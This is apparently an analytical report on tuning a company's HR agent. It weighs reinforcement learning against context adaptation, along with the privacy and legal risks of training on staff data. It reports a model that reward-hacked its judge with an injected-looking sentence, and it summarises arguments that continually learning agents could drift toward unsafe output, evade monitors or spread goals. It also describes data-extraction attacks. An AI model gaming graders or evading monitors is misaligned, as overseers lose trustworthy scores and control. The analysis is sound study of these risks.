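Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did about 10 points worse than reinforcement learning, and the gap was widest on questions that the contract did not answer. The supervised training taught Qwen3 to reproduce GPT-5's successful attempts, so the result only shows that reinforcement learning did better than copying GPT-5. A company that could record its own lawyers at work might get more from supervised training.

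| Model | Recognised that there was no answer | Made up an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 after reinforcement learning | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-5 with the whole contract | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3 after supervised fine-tuning | 5% | 95% |

Only 5% of the supervised examples were unanswerable, and Chan and colleagues suggest that this imbalance explains the poor result. The model trained with reinforcement learning had the same skewed data and still learned to decline unanswerable questions. This ability matters for an HR agent, which will often get questions that no policy covers.

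The quality of the questions also affected accuracy. Scale had removed questions that had missing data or wrong labels, or that lawyers disagreed on. When the team added 500 unverifiable questions to a training set of 2,750, accuracy after 1,000 steps was 5% lower.

Scale doesn't state how it divided the questions between training and testing, which limits what Wexcombe could conclude from the experiment. With about 130 questions per contract, a model could train on 100 questions about one contract and then be tested on the other 30. Part of the gain would then come from knowing the experiment's 30 contracts, whereas the argument for training is that it teaches a better way to read any contract.

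The other weakness is the judge. In an early version, the model learned to end its answers with a separate sentence stating that the question was unanswerable. The layout made this sentence look like part of the judge's instructions, so the judge gave high marks to wrong answers. Scale rewrote the judge's instructions to guard against this and rescored the same models.

| Model | Score from the original judge | Score from the new judge |
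|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, step 100 | 71% | 56% |
| Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, step 300 | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 73% |

Between steps 100 and 300, the model got much worse while its original score rose by 19 points. The new judge barely changed the scores of the two OpenAI models, so it wasn't simply stricter. A company that watched only the original score would have deployed the worse checkpoint. Scale caught the problem, but unlike Wexcombe, it trains models as its business.

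Scale's other case shows why some companies want training inside the boundary. An insurer wanted a model to turn questions about its financial data into database queries, but it could not send that data to outside services. Scale therefore ran open models on its own systems and trained them on 506 examples from the insurer's experts. The best tuned model got 46.9% of queries right, while a much larger open model without tuning got 21.9%. In another comparison, training raised accuracy from 18.8% to 40.6%. These four percentages match 15, 7, 6 and 13 correct answers out of 32. Scale doesn't state the test's size, but if it had only 32 questions, a few lucky answers would noticeably change the result. Scale also has a commercial interest, and an earlier version of the post by Chan, Kalmath and colleagues ends with an invitation to customers.

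Microsoft reports that task completion in its own HR work rose from 13% to 87%. This gain is larger than Scale's but harder to assess, because the launch post doesn't give the number of tasks or define success. Microsoft's head of employee experience says her staff worked with the product teams "until the results were undeniable", so 87% may be the best of several attempts on the same tasks. The starting figure is so low that the first agent may simply have lacked a tool or a document. To show what training contributed, Microsoft would need to test the original weights with the new skills and harness.

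Later claims from customers raise similar difficulties. In Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, AT&T reports that a tuned model beat GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network for a fiftieth of the cost. At Woven by Toyota, which develops driving software, the tuned model produced a usable fix in 44% of cases where fixes from the company's usual models had needed human rework. Since the usual models had failed in all these cases, a different model of equal quality would probably also have fixed some. Microsoft AI's claim that its tuned model for Excel is up to ten times more efficient than GPT-5.4 is a projection of output tokens per dollar, estimated from public prices and serving costs, according to a footnote in the keynote transcript. If the tuned model needed twice as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for a task, its advantage would be halved.

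### Keep the weights fixed and change the context

Supporters of context adaptation want an agent's lessons kept in a form that people can read and delete, such as the two-sentence skill for half-days, rather than in the weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a company can delete a document that misleads an agent, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Wexcombe could return to an earlier checkpoint, but it would also lose everything useful the agent had learned since.

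Access is also easier to control, because a search can check an employee's permissions before it returns a file, whereas a model's weights don't record which file a tendency came from.

Text is also easier to keep when a supplier changes its products. OpenAI notified customers on 7 May 2026 that it would close self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page.

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
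|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI will retire tuned versions of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on 23 October 2026. In June 2026 it also announced the end of reusable prompts, a feature for storing instructions on its platform, and advised customers to move the text into their own code. Customers can't move a tuned OpenAI model to their own systems, because OpenAI doesn't give them the weights. A company that tunes an open model can keep the result, but it must train again when it moves to a newer base model, because an adapter works only with the model it was made for.

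The closure is weak evidence that OpenAI considers training a mistake, because OpenAI's notice included dates but no reason. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer guessed that the company wanted to save money and complained that the closure weakened the main appeal of its services. OpenAI announced the end of its Evals platform and Agent Builder a few weeks later, so it may have been cutting back on developer tools generally. The closure does show that a company can lose the ability to retrain its agent on eight months' notice.

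Microsoft's Agent Optimizer implements the alternative. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* begins with an agent that approves business travel. The agent approves a $4,800 trip without calling the tool that checks the department's budget. A developer adds a rule about cost, which fixes that case but makes the agent escalate every emergency trip. The developer then rewords the rule, which fixes the emergency case but breaks two others.

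The optimizer automatically searches for better wording. A separate model, called the reflector, reads the traces of failed attempts, works out why they failed, and proposes changes, which may include new descriptions of the agent's tools. The optimizer runs each candidate on the same tasks as the existing version and shows the developer which scores rose and which fell. A developer who accepts a change can undo it later. In Microsoft's example, the successful candidate had a new instruction with a $3,000 spending threshold and an escalation rule. The agent then checked the budget and sent the $4,800 trip to a vice-president. Microsoft found that a better reflector improved results more than any other single change, including a better model for the agent, but it gives no figures.

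Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Optimizer in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) reports that an agent's score rose from 0.60 to 0.92 and its pass rate from 71% to 100% in a nine-minute run, with no retraining. These numbers are best taken as a demonstration. Microsoft introduces the agent as a customer support agent for an electronics company, but the program's printed output names it as the travel approver. The post also shows a test set of 15 tasks that the software generated from the agent's own instructions. An agent can improve a great deal on such tasks without getting better at real customers' requests.

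Microsoft is also moving Copilot Tuning to a skill-based design, with general release due in December 2026. According to the notice that itelio reposted, Microsoft will not migrate existing agents automatically, and administrators should expect guidance on reusing models they have already trained. It is unclear from the notice whether the new design will still change any model weights. A related feature, separate from the new tuning service, reached customers in October. *Custom Skills in Declarative Agents are now generally available* (Asböck, 2026) describes skills that package instructions, scripts, templates and files together, and that users can add to any agent.

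Readable changes can still have unexpected effects, as the travel approver's emergency trips show. Microsoft says the reflector has proposed fixes that passed every test and then caused failures on requests outside the test set, and gives this as the reason for the developer's review. But a developer who reads a sensible new rule may not foresee those failures either.

Not everything outside the weights carries over to the next model, either. When Chan and colleagues gave their contract agents a text search tool, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 64% to 67%, but GPT-5's fell from 73% to 68%. Wexcombe could copy its skills to a new model in an afternoon but would have to test them again.

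Microsoft offers customers both approaches. Brady's diagram shows an agent's quality rising through better prompts, model choice, skills, fixes for recurring failures and training. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Foundry's new annotation feature lets experts rate and comment on traces. InfoQ reported that both the optimizer and the training options were still in preview in November 2026. So for a customer, the practical disagreement is over how much to attempt with text before changing the weights.

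### Changing the weights undermines safety testing

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that freezing the weights is important because it ensures that users get the same model that evaluators tested. If the weights keep changing during use, the test results describe an earlier version of the model.

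The Initiative's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Because training favours whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. Its skills and its safety training share the same weights, so no part of it is protected from the updates.

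When the Initiative published the example in January 2026, it expected continual learning in the most advanced models to be a fairly long way off. Cursor's Composer, with its five-hour training cycle, already comes close to CodeBot. Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, but mainly to see whether it has become worse at programming.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives a fuller version of the argument. The post is part of the sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. It distinguishes bounded updates, which keep an agent within some distance of the version its developer tested, from unbounded ones, which can move it arbitrarily far. It also distinguishes legible updates, which people can read, from opaque ones. A two-sentence skill is bounded and legible. Weight training is usually opaque,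 and how far it can move the agent depends on the limits the trainer sets. The KL penalty is one such limit, and Chan and colleagues recommend removing it so that the reward keeps rising.

The writers describe three ways an agent's goals might change. In one, the developer loses control over how the agent generalises from its training. A developer can choose practice tasks carefully and remove those that reward bad behaviour, but at work the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The writers compare it to staff who bill by the hour, who can become less honest about their time, and people in sales, who often become better at manipulation. If Wexcombe rewarded its agent for closing tickets quickly, the agent might learn to discourage employees from asking for leave they are owed. It might then start discouraging people in other tasks too.

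Another possibility is what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematisation, in which an agent starts treating its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The writers compare this to a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian. They think an agent might reflect on its goals when two of them conflict, when its developer asks it to, or when human preferences are unclear. It might also do so after changing its mind about something basic, such as what consciousness is. An agent without lasting memory loses any conclusion at the end of the session, but an agent that learns can keep it and apply it everywhere. The new values might be better than the old ones, but they would be hard to predict. The writers acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about what would trigger the process.

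Goals might also spread from one copy of an agent to others through shared memory or shared weight updates. The writers cite Alex Mallen, who expects values that favor long-term influence to spread most easily, because an agent with such values has a reason to pass them on. Their evidence is that some chatbots adopt a persona and encourage users to post prompts that recreate it elsewhere. Those chatbots need people to carry the persona between conversations, but agents with shared memory could pass goals on without human help.

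These routes could combine. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general goal through reflection, and pass that goal to other copies.

The post also argues that an agent that learns in use takes away the "last-mover advantage" of the developer's safety measures. Today these measures come after the rest of the training, so no later learning can undo them. Tests before release also become less informative, because evaluators can't easily recreate months of experience on the job. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from a model's original training data, but the agent could learn the same material later. Someone who wanted to teach it harmful skills could supply examples one at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

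Monitoring could suffer in the same way. If a company uses a weaker but trusted model to monitor the agent, and the agent is trained on the monitor's verdicts, it will gradually learn to get past the monitor. The writers suggest not updating the agent's weights on any output the monitor rejects. They also suggest repeating a little of the agent's character training, which teaches it the values its developer intends, before each new version is deployed.

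Much of this argument also applies to persistent memory, so keeping the weights fixed doesn't fully answer it. A shared memory can carry a bad conclusion from one session to the next, and tests with an empty memory won't show how the agent behaves with a full one. The writers still prefer memory in plain text because people and monitoring software can read it, though they admit that an agent can copy the text files that define its behaviour far more easily than its own weights. They also expect continual learning to have some benefits, including faster correction when an agent behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation.

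The case for this view rests mostly on reasoning and analogy, and its more dramatic parts concern agents that learn far more freely than anything Wexcombe would deploy. The writers think it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will publicly release agents with unbounded, opaque updates. The Initiative does not object in principle to separate updates that are each evaluated, which is how Wexcombe's yearly tuning would work. For that evaluation, Wexcombe would probably test whether its agent still handles leave correctly, but it may have neither the expertise nor the budget to repeat the model developer's tests for dangerous behaviour.

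### Six questions that divide the three views

The three groups want many of the same things, including useful agents and protected data. Much of their disagreement comes from different expectations about six factual questions.

1. Does private information stay protected once it has shaped the weights? Microsoft relies on tenant isolation and inherited access controls. Supporters of context adaptation doubt that a company can control what a model reveals as precisely as it controls a search.
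2. What does the law require when a company trains an agent on staff and customer data? If Wexcombe had to retrain whenever someone made a valid deletion request, training would cost much more than the vendors' comparisons suggest.
3. Does the reward measure what the organisation wants? Scale's gains are valuable only if the judge is right, and its first judge was badly wrong. The Agent Optimizer also works towards a score, so this question affects both approaches.
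4. How do an agent's own output and hostile input enter its next training round? Supporters of training expect a cycle in which use produces better data and better data produces a better agent. The same cycle could reinforce the agent's mistakes, or material that an outsider has planted.
5. Does training on narrow tasks weaken a model's general safety behaviour? The concern about safety testing is much stronger if lessons about leave requests can change how the agent responds to a request for malware.
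6. Can testing and rollback keep up with an agent that changes? If a company can test every new version thoroughly and withdraw a bad one quickly, weight training becomes easier to defend, even to people who worry about the last-mover advantage.

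## Whether private information stays protected once it has shaped the weights

When someone at Wexcombe opens a sick-leave file, the file store checks her account against the list of people who may read it. If she moves to another job, an administrator takes her off the list and the file no longer opens for her. A tuned model has no such list. It uses the same weights for every user, and no group of weights corresponds to one document. A company can control who uses the model, but it can't switch off whatever the model learned from a file for users who aren't allowed to read that file.

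### Manager-only files and an agent for everyone

Suppose Wexcombe trains its HR agent on 300 case notes that only its 420 managers may read. The notes explain how managers dealt with unusual requests for unpaid leave, so they are good training material. One records that a driver at the Hull depot took ten weeks off for alcohol treatment. HR then shares the agent with all 6,000 employees.

Another driver asks the agent what counts as a good reason for long unpaid leave. An untuned agent would search with his permissions and find the public policy but none of the notes. The tuned agent might mention, without searching, that a driver at Hull once got ten weeks for treatment. This would be memorisation, which means that the weights store training content in a form someone can recover. The leak would harm the Hull driver even if the agent's wording differed from the note's.

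Leaks can also be less direct. Someone with the right tools might work out that the training set included a note about her, a technique researchers call membership inference. Only people with unusual requests have such notes, so this would reveal that she had made one. The agent might also learn an unpublished rule that managers follow, such as refusing a second long absence within five years. Wexcombe may have restricted the notes partly to keep that rule confidential, even though it identifies nobody.

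### How much information a grade carries

If HR uses a case note as an example in supervised fine-tuning, training directly makes the model more likely to produce the note's words. In reinforcement learning, the grader contributes only a score, which conveys far less information.

A pass-or-fail grade has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. If the agent passes a share *p* of its attempts, the average information per grade is

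*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

This equals 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.47 bits when *p* is 0.9, because a pass is then more predictable. 10,000 attempts graded pass or fail therefore convey at most 10,000 bits through the reward, or 1,250 bytes, which is about 200 words of ordinary text. A score with 11 levels can carry more, up to about 3.5 bits per attempt. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) also describes the score from a reward model (a model that learns to grade from human ratings) as a low-information signal.

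The limit protects information that only the grader has. If a hidden check contains the number of weeks that a manager approved, the agent can learn that number only through passes and failures. But the weight change depends on more than the grade. For attempt *i*, it is roughly proportional to

*A*<sub>i</sub> × ∇ log *p*(text of attempt *i* | prompt)

where *A*<sub>i</sub> is the advantage and the second factor, the gradient, is the direction in which changing the weights makes that text more probable. The grade determines the sign and size of the change, while the prompt and the agent's text determine its direction. If 10,000 attempts have 3,000 tokens each, training uses 30 million tokens of text, which could contain a great many private facts.

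If the agent opens the Hull driver's file during practice and repeats her diagnosis in a reply that scores well, training makes the agent more likely to write that diagnosis after similar requests. The company can exclude tool results from the text that training makes more likely, but that text still includes anything the agent copies from them into its reasoning or reply.

Models retain text that they wrote themselves. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models memorised false answers they had produced during reinforcement learning, most strongly on the hardest questions. They kept earlier errors while learning new ones, and were less likely to abstain after training had reinforced an error. Adding a KL penalty didn't solve the problem. These answers were false rather than private, but a private fact in the agent's output would reach the weights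 by the same route. At Wexcombe, an invented diagnosis could also harm a colleague.

### From code completion in 2024 to agents' training data

Pappu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model that completes code. They had a larger model write 6,554 short Python programs. They counted a program as memorised if the trained model, given the program's beginning, reproduced what came next almost exactly and a control model that had never seen the program did not. The control is important because a good coding model can finish many programs correctly without having seen them.

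| How the programs entered training | Share memorised |
|---|---|
| As examples in supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| As training data for the reward model | 0.9% |
| As prompts in reinforcement learning, after 70 passes | Under 0.5% |

Some programs contained file paths that looked like personal data, such as a named person's research folder. The supervised model reproduced these paths in 50% of completions, while a model that learned from them only through the reward model never reproduced them.

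Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what supervised training had already stored, though. Of 319 programs that a model had memorised in fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorised after reinforcement learning, although the paper's abstract describes this as a majority. With a strong KL penalty, a fine-tuned model still reproduced personal file paths in 54.8% of completions. A weak penalty reduced this to 12.6% but let the model memorise more of its reinforcement learning prompts. A company that uses both stages therefore can't rely on reinforcement learning to remove private data memorised during fine-tuning.

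Learning directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers was closer to supervised training. Two Google models trained this way memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the ordinary programs. The method is related to DPO, which compliance officers used to teach the financial advisers' agent to avoid subtle violations. The officers' comparisons might therefore leave more client details in the weights than the automatic scores did.

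The experiment used single completions without tools, so it didn't test an agent that reads private files and writes about them. A 2025 review, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, noted little research on how memorisation carries through reinforcement learning. Later work has partly filled this gap, mostly using mathematics questions.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model whose developers released its reinforcement learning questions. They prompted it 100,000 times with only the opening of its chat format. It wrote out some of its training questions word for word, followed by reasoning and an answer. Reinforcement learning had also made the model more likely to produce many of its training questions, in some cases raising the probability from 10<sup>−11</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup>. The researchers found this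 surprising because the method doesn't train the model to write questions, and they don't know the mechanism. They compared probabilities before and after training only for the training questions, so some of the increase may come from general familiarity with questions of that kind.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison on a small scale in *From Representation to Readout*. They mixed 64 mathematics questions into a set of 640 reinforcement learning prompts and held back another 64. They also trained a model on the same material with supervised fine-tuning. They tested whether training questions could be identified from the probability the model assigned to their reference solutions. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training item gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen outside item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation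 gives 1.

| Qwen2-7B model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 |
| After one supervised pass | 0.661 |
| After two supervised passes | 0.908 |
| After a matching amount of reinforcement learning | 0.494 |

This test detected no trace of the 64 questions after reinforcement learning, but the model's accuracy on them rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on the other 64 fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The gap between the two groups is uncertain because there were so few questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points.

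*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on such changes. For each question, the test samples several answers from the tuned model and the original, then compares how often each model is right and how far the word probabilities have moved. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.84 for Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights. With only one false alarm allowed per 1,000 outside questions, the test found 7% to 15% of the training questions. It worked best on questions where training had changed the results, and was close to guessing on those the original model already answered correctly every time. On tool use and instruction following, the AUROC was around 0.7.

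An ordinary Wexcombe employee couldn't run this test from a chat window, because it needs the original model and the exact probability of each word. The attack by Barbero and colleagues needs control of the chat format. Both the test and the attack become realistic if someone copies the weights or Wexcombe releases them to a partner.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* that training on ordinary factual questions can make a model reveal more of the private data it has memorized. They asked three models for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public, excluding anyone whose address could be worked out from their name. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions with no personal data in them and asked again. DeepSeek-V3.1,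 the largest model, gave 31 of the addresses before training and 74 afterwards. None of the models ever produced the addresses of 100 invented employees, so they were recalling real addresses rather than guessing better.

The usual checks would not have detected the change. DeepSeek's refusal rate stayed at 8.78%, and Zhang and Mireshghallah saw no sustained drop in its score on a short general knowledge test during training. They report results from the checkpoint with the highest recall, so the figures are closer to a worst case than an average. They also trained without a KL penalty and tested only email addresses from one company.

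Pappu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced recall of earlier material, while Zhang and Mireshghallah found the opposite. The choice of reward may explain the difference. In the Enron experiment, the model was rewarded for recalling rare facts from its weights, which may have made other rare facts easier to retrieve. Rewarding an HR agent for recalling leave balances from its weights could have the same effect. Rewarding it for looking up the balance in the database would be safer and more accurate.

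### What Microsoft's documents promise

Microsoft's rule for Frontier Tuning limits a tuned model to people who could see its training data. This removes the need to control individual sentences, but it can greatly reduce the number of people who can use the model. Suppose Wexcombe trains one model on three sets of documents.

| Training material | People who may read it |
|---|---|
| Staff handbook | 6,000 employees |
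| Case notes on unpaid leave | 420 managers |
| Sick-leave files | 12 HR officers |

If the 12 officers are also allowed to read the case notes, they are the only people who may use the model. If each officer can open only the sick-leave files for her own region, nobody may use it, and Wexcombe would have to train on less data or weaken the rule. Microsoft doesn't explain in its launch post how a model inherits permissions that differ from file to file, or what happens to an existing model when those permissions change.

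In Copilot Tuning, at least in its early-access form, the person building the agent first chooses which security groups will use it, and Microsoft automatically excludes from training any files those groups can't access. Microsoft also suggests other groups so that the model can safely train on as much material as possible. If HR chose all staff, the manager-only notes would never reach the weights. This is much better than trying to hide the notes after training.

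Permission changes made after tuning are the weak point, because the system captures permissions when tuning takes place. Suppose a grievance letter sits in an open folder by mistake, and HR restricts it a week after the tuning run. The live file is then safe, but the snapshot and the weights still reflect the old permission. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the agent's owner can also change who has access to the agent at any time. Microsoft doesn't say there whether the system checks new users against the permissions it captured.

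The source's retention policies, which set how long a company keeps its records, don't apply to the snapshot, and neither do data loss prevention policies. If Wexcombe deletes HR tickets after 12 months, the snapshot may keep copies for as long as the tuned agent is active, up to two years. To enforce the 12-month limit, Wexcombe would have to record which tickets were used to train each agent, and retrain the agent when those tickets were due for deletion.

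Microsoft promises that tuned agents return only what the user may see. Software can enforce this for documents that the agent retrieves, but not for a sentence that comes from the weights, because there is no file whose permissions it can check. Excluding restricted files before training makes the promise plausible at the time of tuning, provided that the permissions were right and the agent's audience stays the same.

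Microsoft's documentation for agent builders also recommends reinforcement learning when a company wants its model to avoid retrieving content from sensitive sources, such as documents with access restrictions. Wexcombe could give an attempt a reward of 0 whenever the agent opens a restricted file. The agent would learn to open such files less often, but the training would not guarantee that it never opened one. If it still did so in one of every 1,000 conversations, 6,000 conversations a week would produce about six breaches. A curious employee could also keep rewording a request until the agent opened the file.

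For files the user may not read, the check should be in the file store, which will refuse every request from an account that isn't on the access list, whatever the model writes. Wexcombe could still use learned avoidance for files that a user may read but that the task doesn't require, such as a manager's notes on her whole team when she asks about her own leave.

### Keeping private data out of the weights, or out of reach

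Wexcombe could train one model for each access group or, with less compute, one LoRA adapter for each. The login system would then decide which adapter to load, so permissions would be enforced again. A driver would get the staff adapter and a manager the manager adapter, and someone who changed jobs would change adapters the same day. But each combination of access might need its own adapter, training data and tests, and five restricted folders allow up to 32 combinations. Wexcombe's 400 practice tasks wouldn't be enough for that many, but two or three broad groups might be manageable.

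Researchers have also proposed permissioned language models, which build this selection into the model. One design trains an adapter for each domain of data and activates or combines only those that the user's credentials allow. The company then needs one adapter for each domain rather than one for each combination, so five folders would need five adapters. It must still check that adapters that behave well separately also behave well together, and that each domain contains only files with the same permissions.

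Adapters may reduce memorisation even when all staff share one. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, LoRA led to far less memorisation than changing all the weights, with almost no copied text. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that methods that tune the prompt performed competitively with methods that tune the model's parameters, and were less vulnerable to membership inference at every model size. These results support leaving the model's weights unchanged.

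Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of an observed reduction. Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record, and let *M* be a training procedure with some randomness in it. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible resulting models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

So whatever someone finds in the final model would have been almost as likely without the record. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets how close "almost" is, and *δ* (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the Hull driver's note was in the training set. The table shows how sure he can become after studying the model, with *δ* at 0.

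| *ε* | *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

An *ε* of 8 therefore guarantees very little, although actual attacks may be much less successful than the limit allows. To get this guarantee, the training program usually caps how much each record can contribute to a weight change and then adds random noise. A smaller *ε* requires more noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn anything that appears in only a few records.

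A company also has to decide what one record is. If the guarantee covers single tickets and an employee has 12 of them, the limit for her as a person is 12*ε*. Reinforcement learning complicates this because the agent may see the same employee's details in a practice database across hundreds of tasks. Differential privacy doesn't replace access control. If 100 of the case notes follow the managers' unpublished rule on second absences, removing one note hardly changes what the model learns, so the guarantee allows the model to learn the rule and repeat it to everyone.

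*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares ways to stop Llama models from revealing names in their training data. None eliminated leakage. Differential privacy reduced it most consistently on the model with 1 billion weights, with little loss of performance, while DPO was markedly more effective on the larger model. *TRAP* (2026) reports a newer defence that outperformed many existing ones on student essays, clinical case reports and invented job applicants' files, in models with up to 8 billion weights. It lowered the worst leakage but did not rule it out. These experiments used supervised training, so Wexcombe would have to test such defences again on an agent that learns from its own attempts.

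Redaction removes private details before training. A program can replace the Hull driver's name and employee number fairly reliably, but it may leave "the only night driver at Hull on a part-time contract", from which her colleagues would recognise her. If it also removes the depot, shift and contract, it may destroy the facts that determine the right answer. For reinforcement learning, Wexcombe can avoid much of this trade-off by giving the agent invented employees, as in ThinkingBox. Someone still has to make sure that the invented cases don't follow real ones too closely.

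An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. It could block diagnoses, salaries and the names of people other than the user. But an employee may legitimately ask about her own diagnosis, and a manager about a team member's absence, so the filter must account for who is asking about whom. It also has to recognise paraphrases. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, a model reproduced a training question with different answer options. A standard text comparison scored the pair at about 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text, while a comparison of meaning scored it at 0.99. They estimate that matching text alone missed at least nine tenths of the training data that their method could recover.

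### Removing one person's data

If the Hull driver asks Wexcombe to delete her data, HR can find her file and remove it. The effect of her data on the weights is much harder to isolate. Each training step changes many weights at once, and the next step starts from the changed weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent also uses those weights to produce its later attempts, so her record can influence attempts that never mention her. Subtracting its effect would require knowing how the rest of training would have gone without it.

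Unlearning methods try to approximate the result by training the model further, for example by making certain text less probable. The company then has to verify that the information is gone. An agent's failure to answer questions about the driver is weak evidence of this, because Zhang and Mireshghallah found that addresses a model rarely revealed became much easier to extract after unrelated training. If Wexcombe unlearned the driver's case in March and tuned the agent on new leave tasks in June, the information might come back.

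An attacker can also uncover traces of a model's training data by training it further. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reconstructing candidate texts, then uses differences in its success to detect which texts were in the training data. In one setting, where the model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, detection reached 98.4%. The attacker needs to be able to train the model, so outsiders could do this with open or stolen weights, and staff with tuning rights might be able to do it inside the company.

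A membership test doesn't reliably show whether data has been removed either. The likelihood test that Dai and colleagues used scored 0.494 on their reinforcement-trained model, which is what you would expect if the 64 questions had never been in the training set. An auditor who relied on it would have certified that the data had been deleted when it hadn't. An ideal check would compare the unlearned model with one trained from the start without the driver's data, but a company that had trained the second model could deploy that one instead.

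The dependable method is therefore to delete the whole tuned model and retrain without her records. Nobody has to find her influence, because the new weights never receive it. Microsoft's guide also recommends handling deletion requests by deleting the tuned agent, which removes its model and snapshot. Switching off tuning for the whole company would not be enough, because existing agents remain in use according to the guide's table of settings, although another passage says that the setting blocks them. An administrator who needs to stop a leak immediately can block the individual agent while the company prepares a replacement.

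Retraining works only if Wexcombe also finds the driver's data in everything that feeds the new run. Her details may appear in the practice tasks that HR wrote from her tickets, in recorded trajectories, and in the answers that staff compared and rated. The new run must start from the original model, because any old checkpoint may already contain what she asked the company to remove. Wexcombe would then delete the old checkpoints and adapters and repeat its tests. If the company had built a separate adapter for managers and used her case only in that one, it could keep the staff adapter unchanged.

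The supplier also has to allow another training run. Once OpenAI's fine-tuning platform has closed, a company that needs to remove a person's data from a tuned OpenAI model will have to give up the model. Training on invented employees from the start reduces this risk, because Wexcombe can delete a real person's file without changing the weights if nothing from the file went into training. How often a company would face a removal request depends on the legal right to erasure and its exceptions.

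## What the law requires when an agent is trained on staff and customer data

Wexcombe could keep all its HR tickets inside its own tenant and still break the law by training on them. Training counts as a use of personal data under the GDPR, so in addition to storing the data securely, the company must have a valid reason for the training, tell people about it, and use no more data than the training requires.

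The UK version of the GDPR, which has kept most of the EU's rules, covers Wexcombe's employees in Hull. If the company also has a depot in Hamburg, the EU's GDPR covers the staff there, and the EU's AI Act covers the agent's work there. The AI Act sets duties mainly according to what an AI system is for.

### Who is responsible for a tuning run

Under the GDPR, a processor handles personal data on a controller's instructions. Microsoft describes itself as the processor in Copilot Tuning and leaves the customer to decide which data is appropriate. If someone in Wexcombe's HR team selects a folder that contains sick notes, Wexcombe is responsible for the mistake. But each company's role depends on what it actually does, so a supplier that used Wexcombe's tickets to improve a product for other customers would become a controller for that use.

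Article 35 requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before any processing that is likely to put their rights at high risk. Microsoft's guide for administrators states that Copilot Tuning "doesn't inherently require" one. It leaves the decision to the customer, who should consider the type and scale of the data, the rules of the industry, and whether the agent will make automated decisions. That is fair, since some customers will tune it only on engineering manuals, but Wexcombe should expect to need an assessment. Under the European regulators' guidelines, any two of nine warning signs are usually enough to require one. Wexcombe's plan has at least three: the tickets include health data, the technology is new, and employees count as vulnerable because they can't easily refuse their employer.

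The customer also has to check where the data goes. Some companies pay Microsoft for Multi-Geo, which lets them store different employees' data in different regions. Neither Multi-Geo nor Advanced Data Residency, the stricter guarantee on storage location, covers Copilot Tuning during the preview. Wexcombe might keep its Hamburg files in Germany but copy them into a snapshot that Microsoft stores in the wider region assigned to the whole tenant. This may be lawful, because the GDPR doesn't require storage in a single country, but it could break a promise to staff or customers. If the data left the European Economic Area, Wexcombe would also have to meet the GDPR's rules on international transfers.

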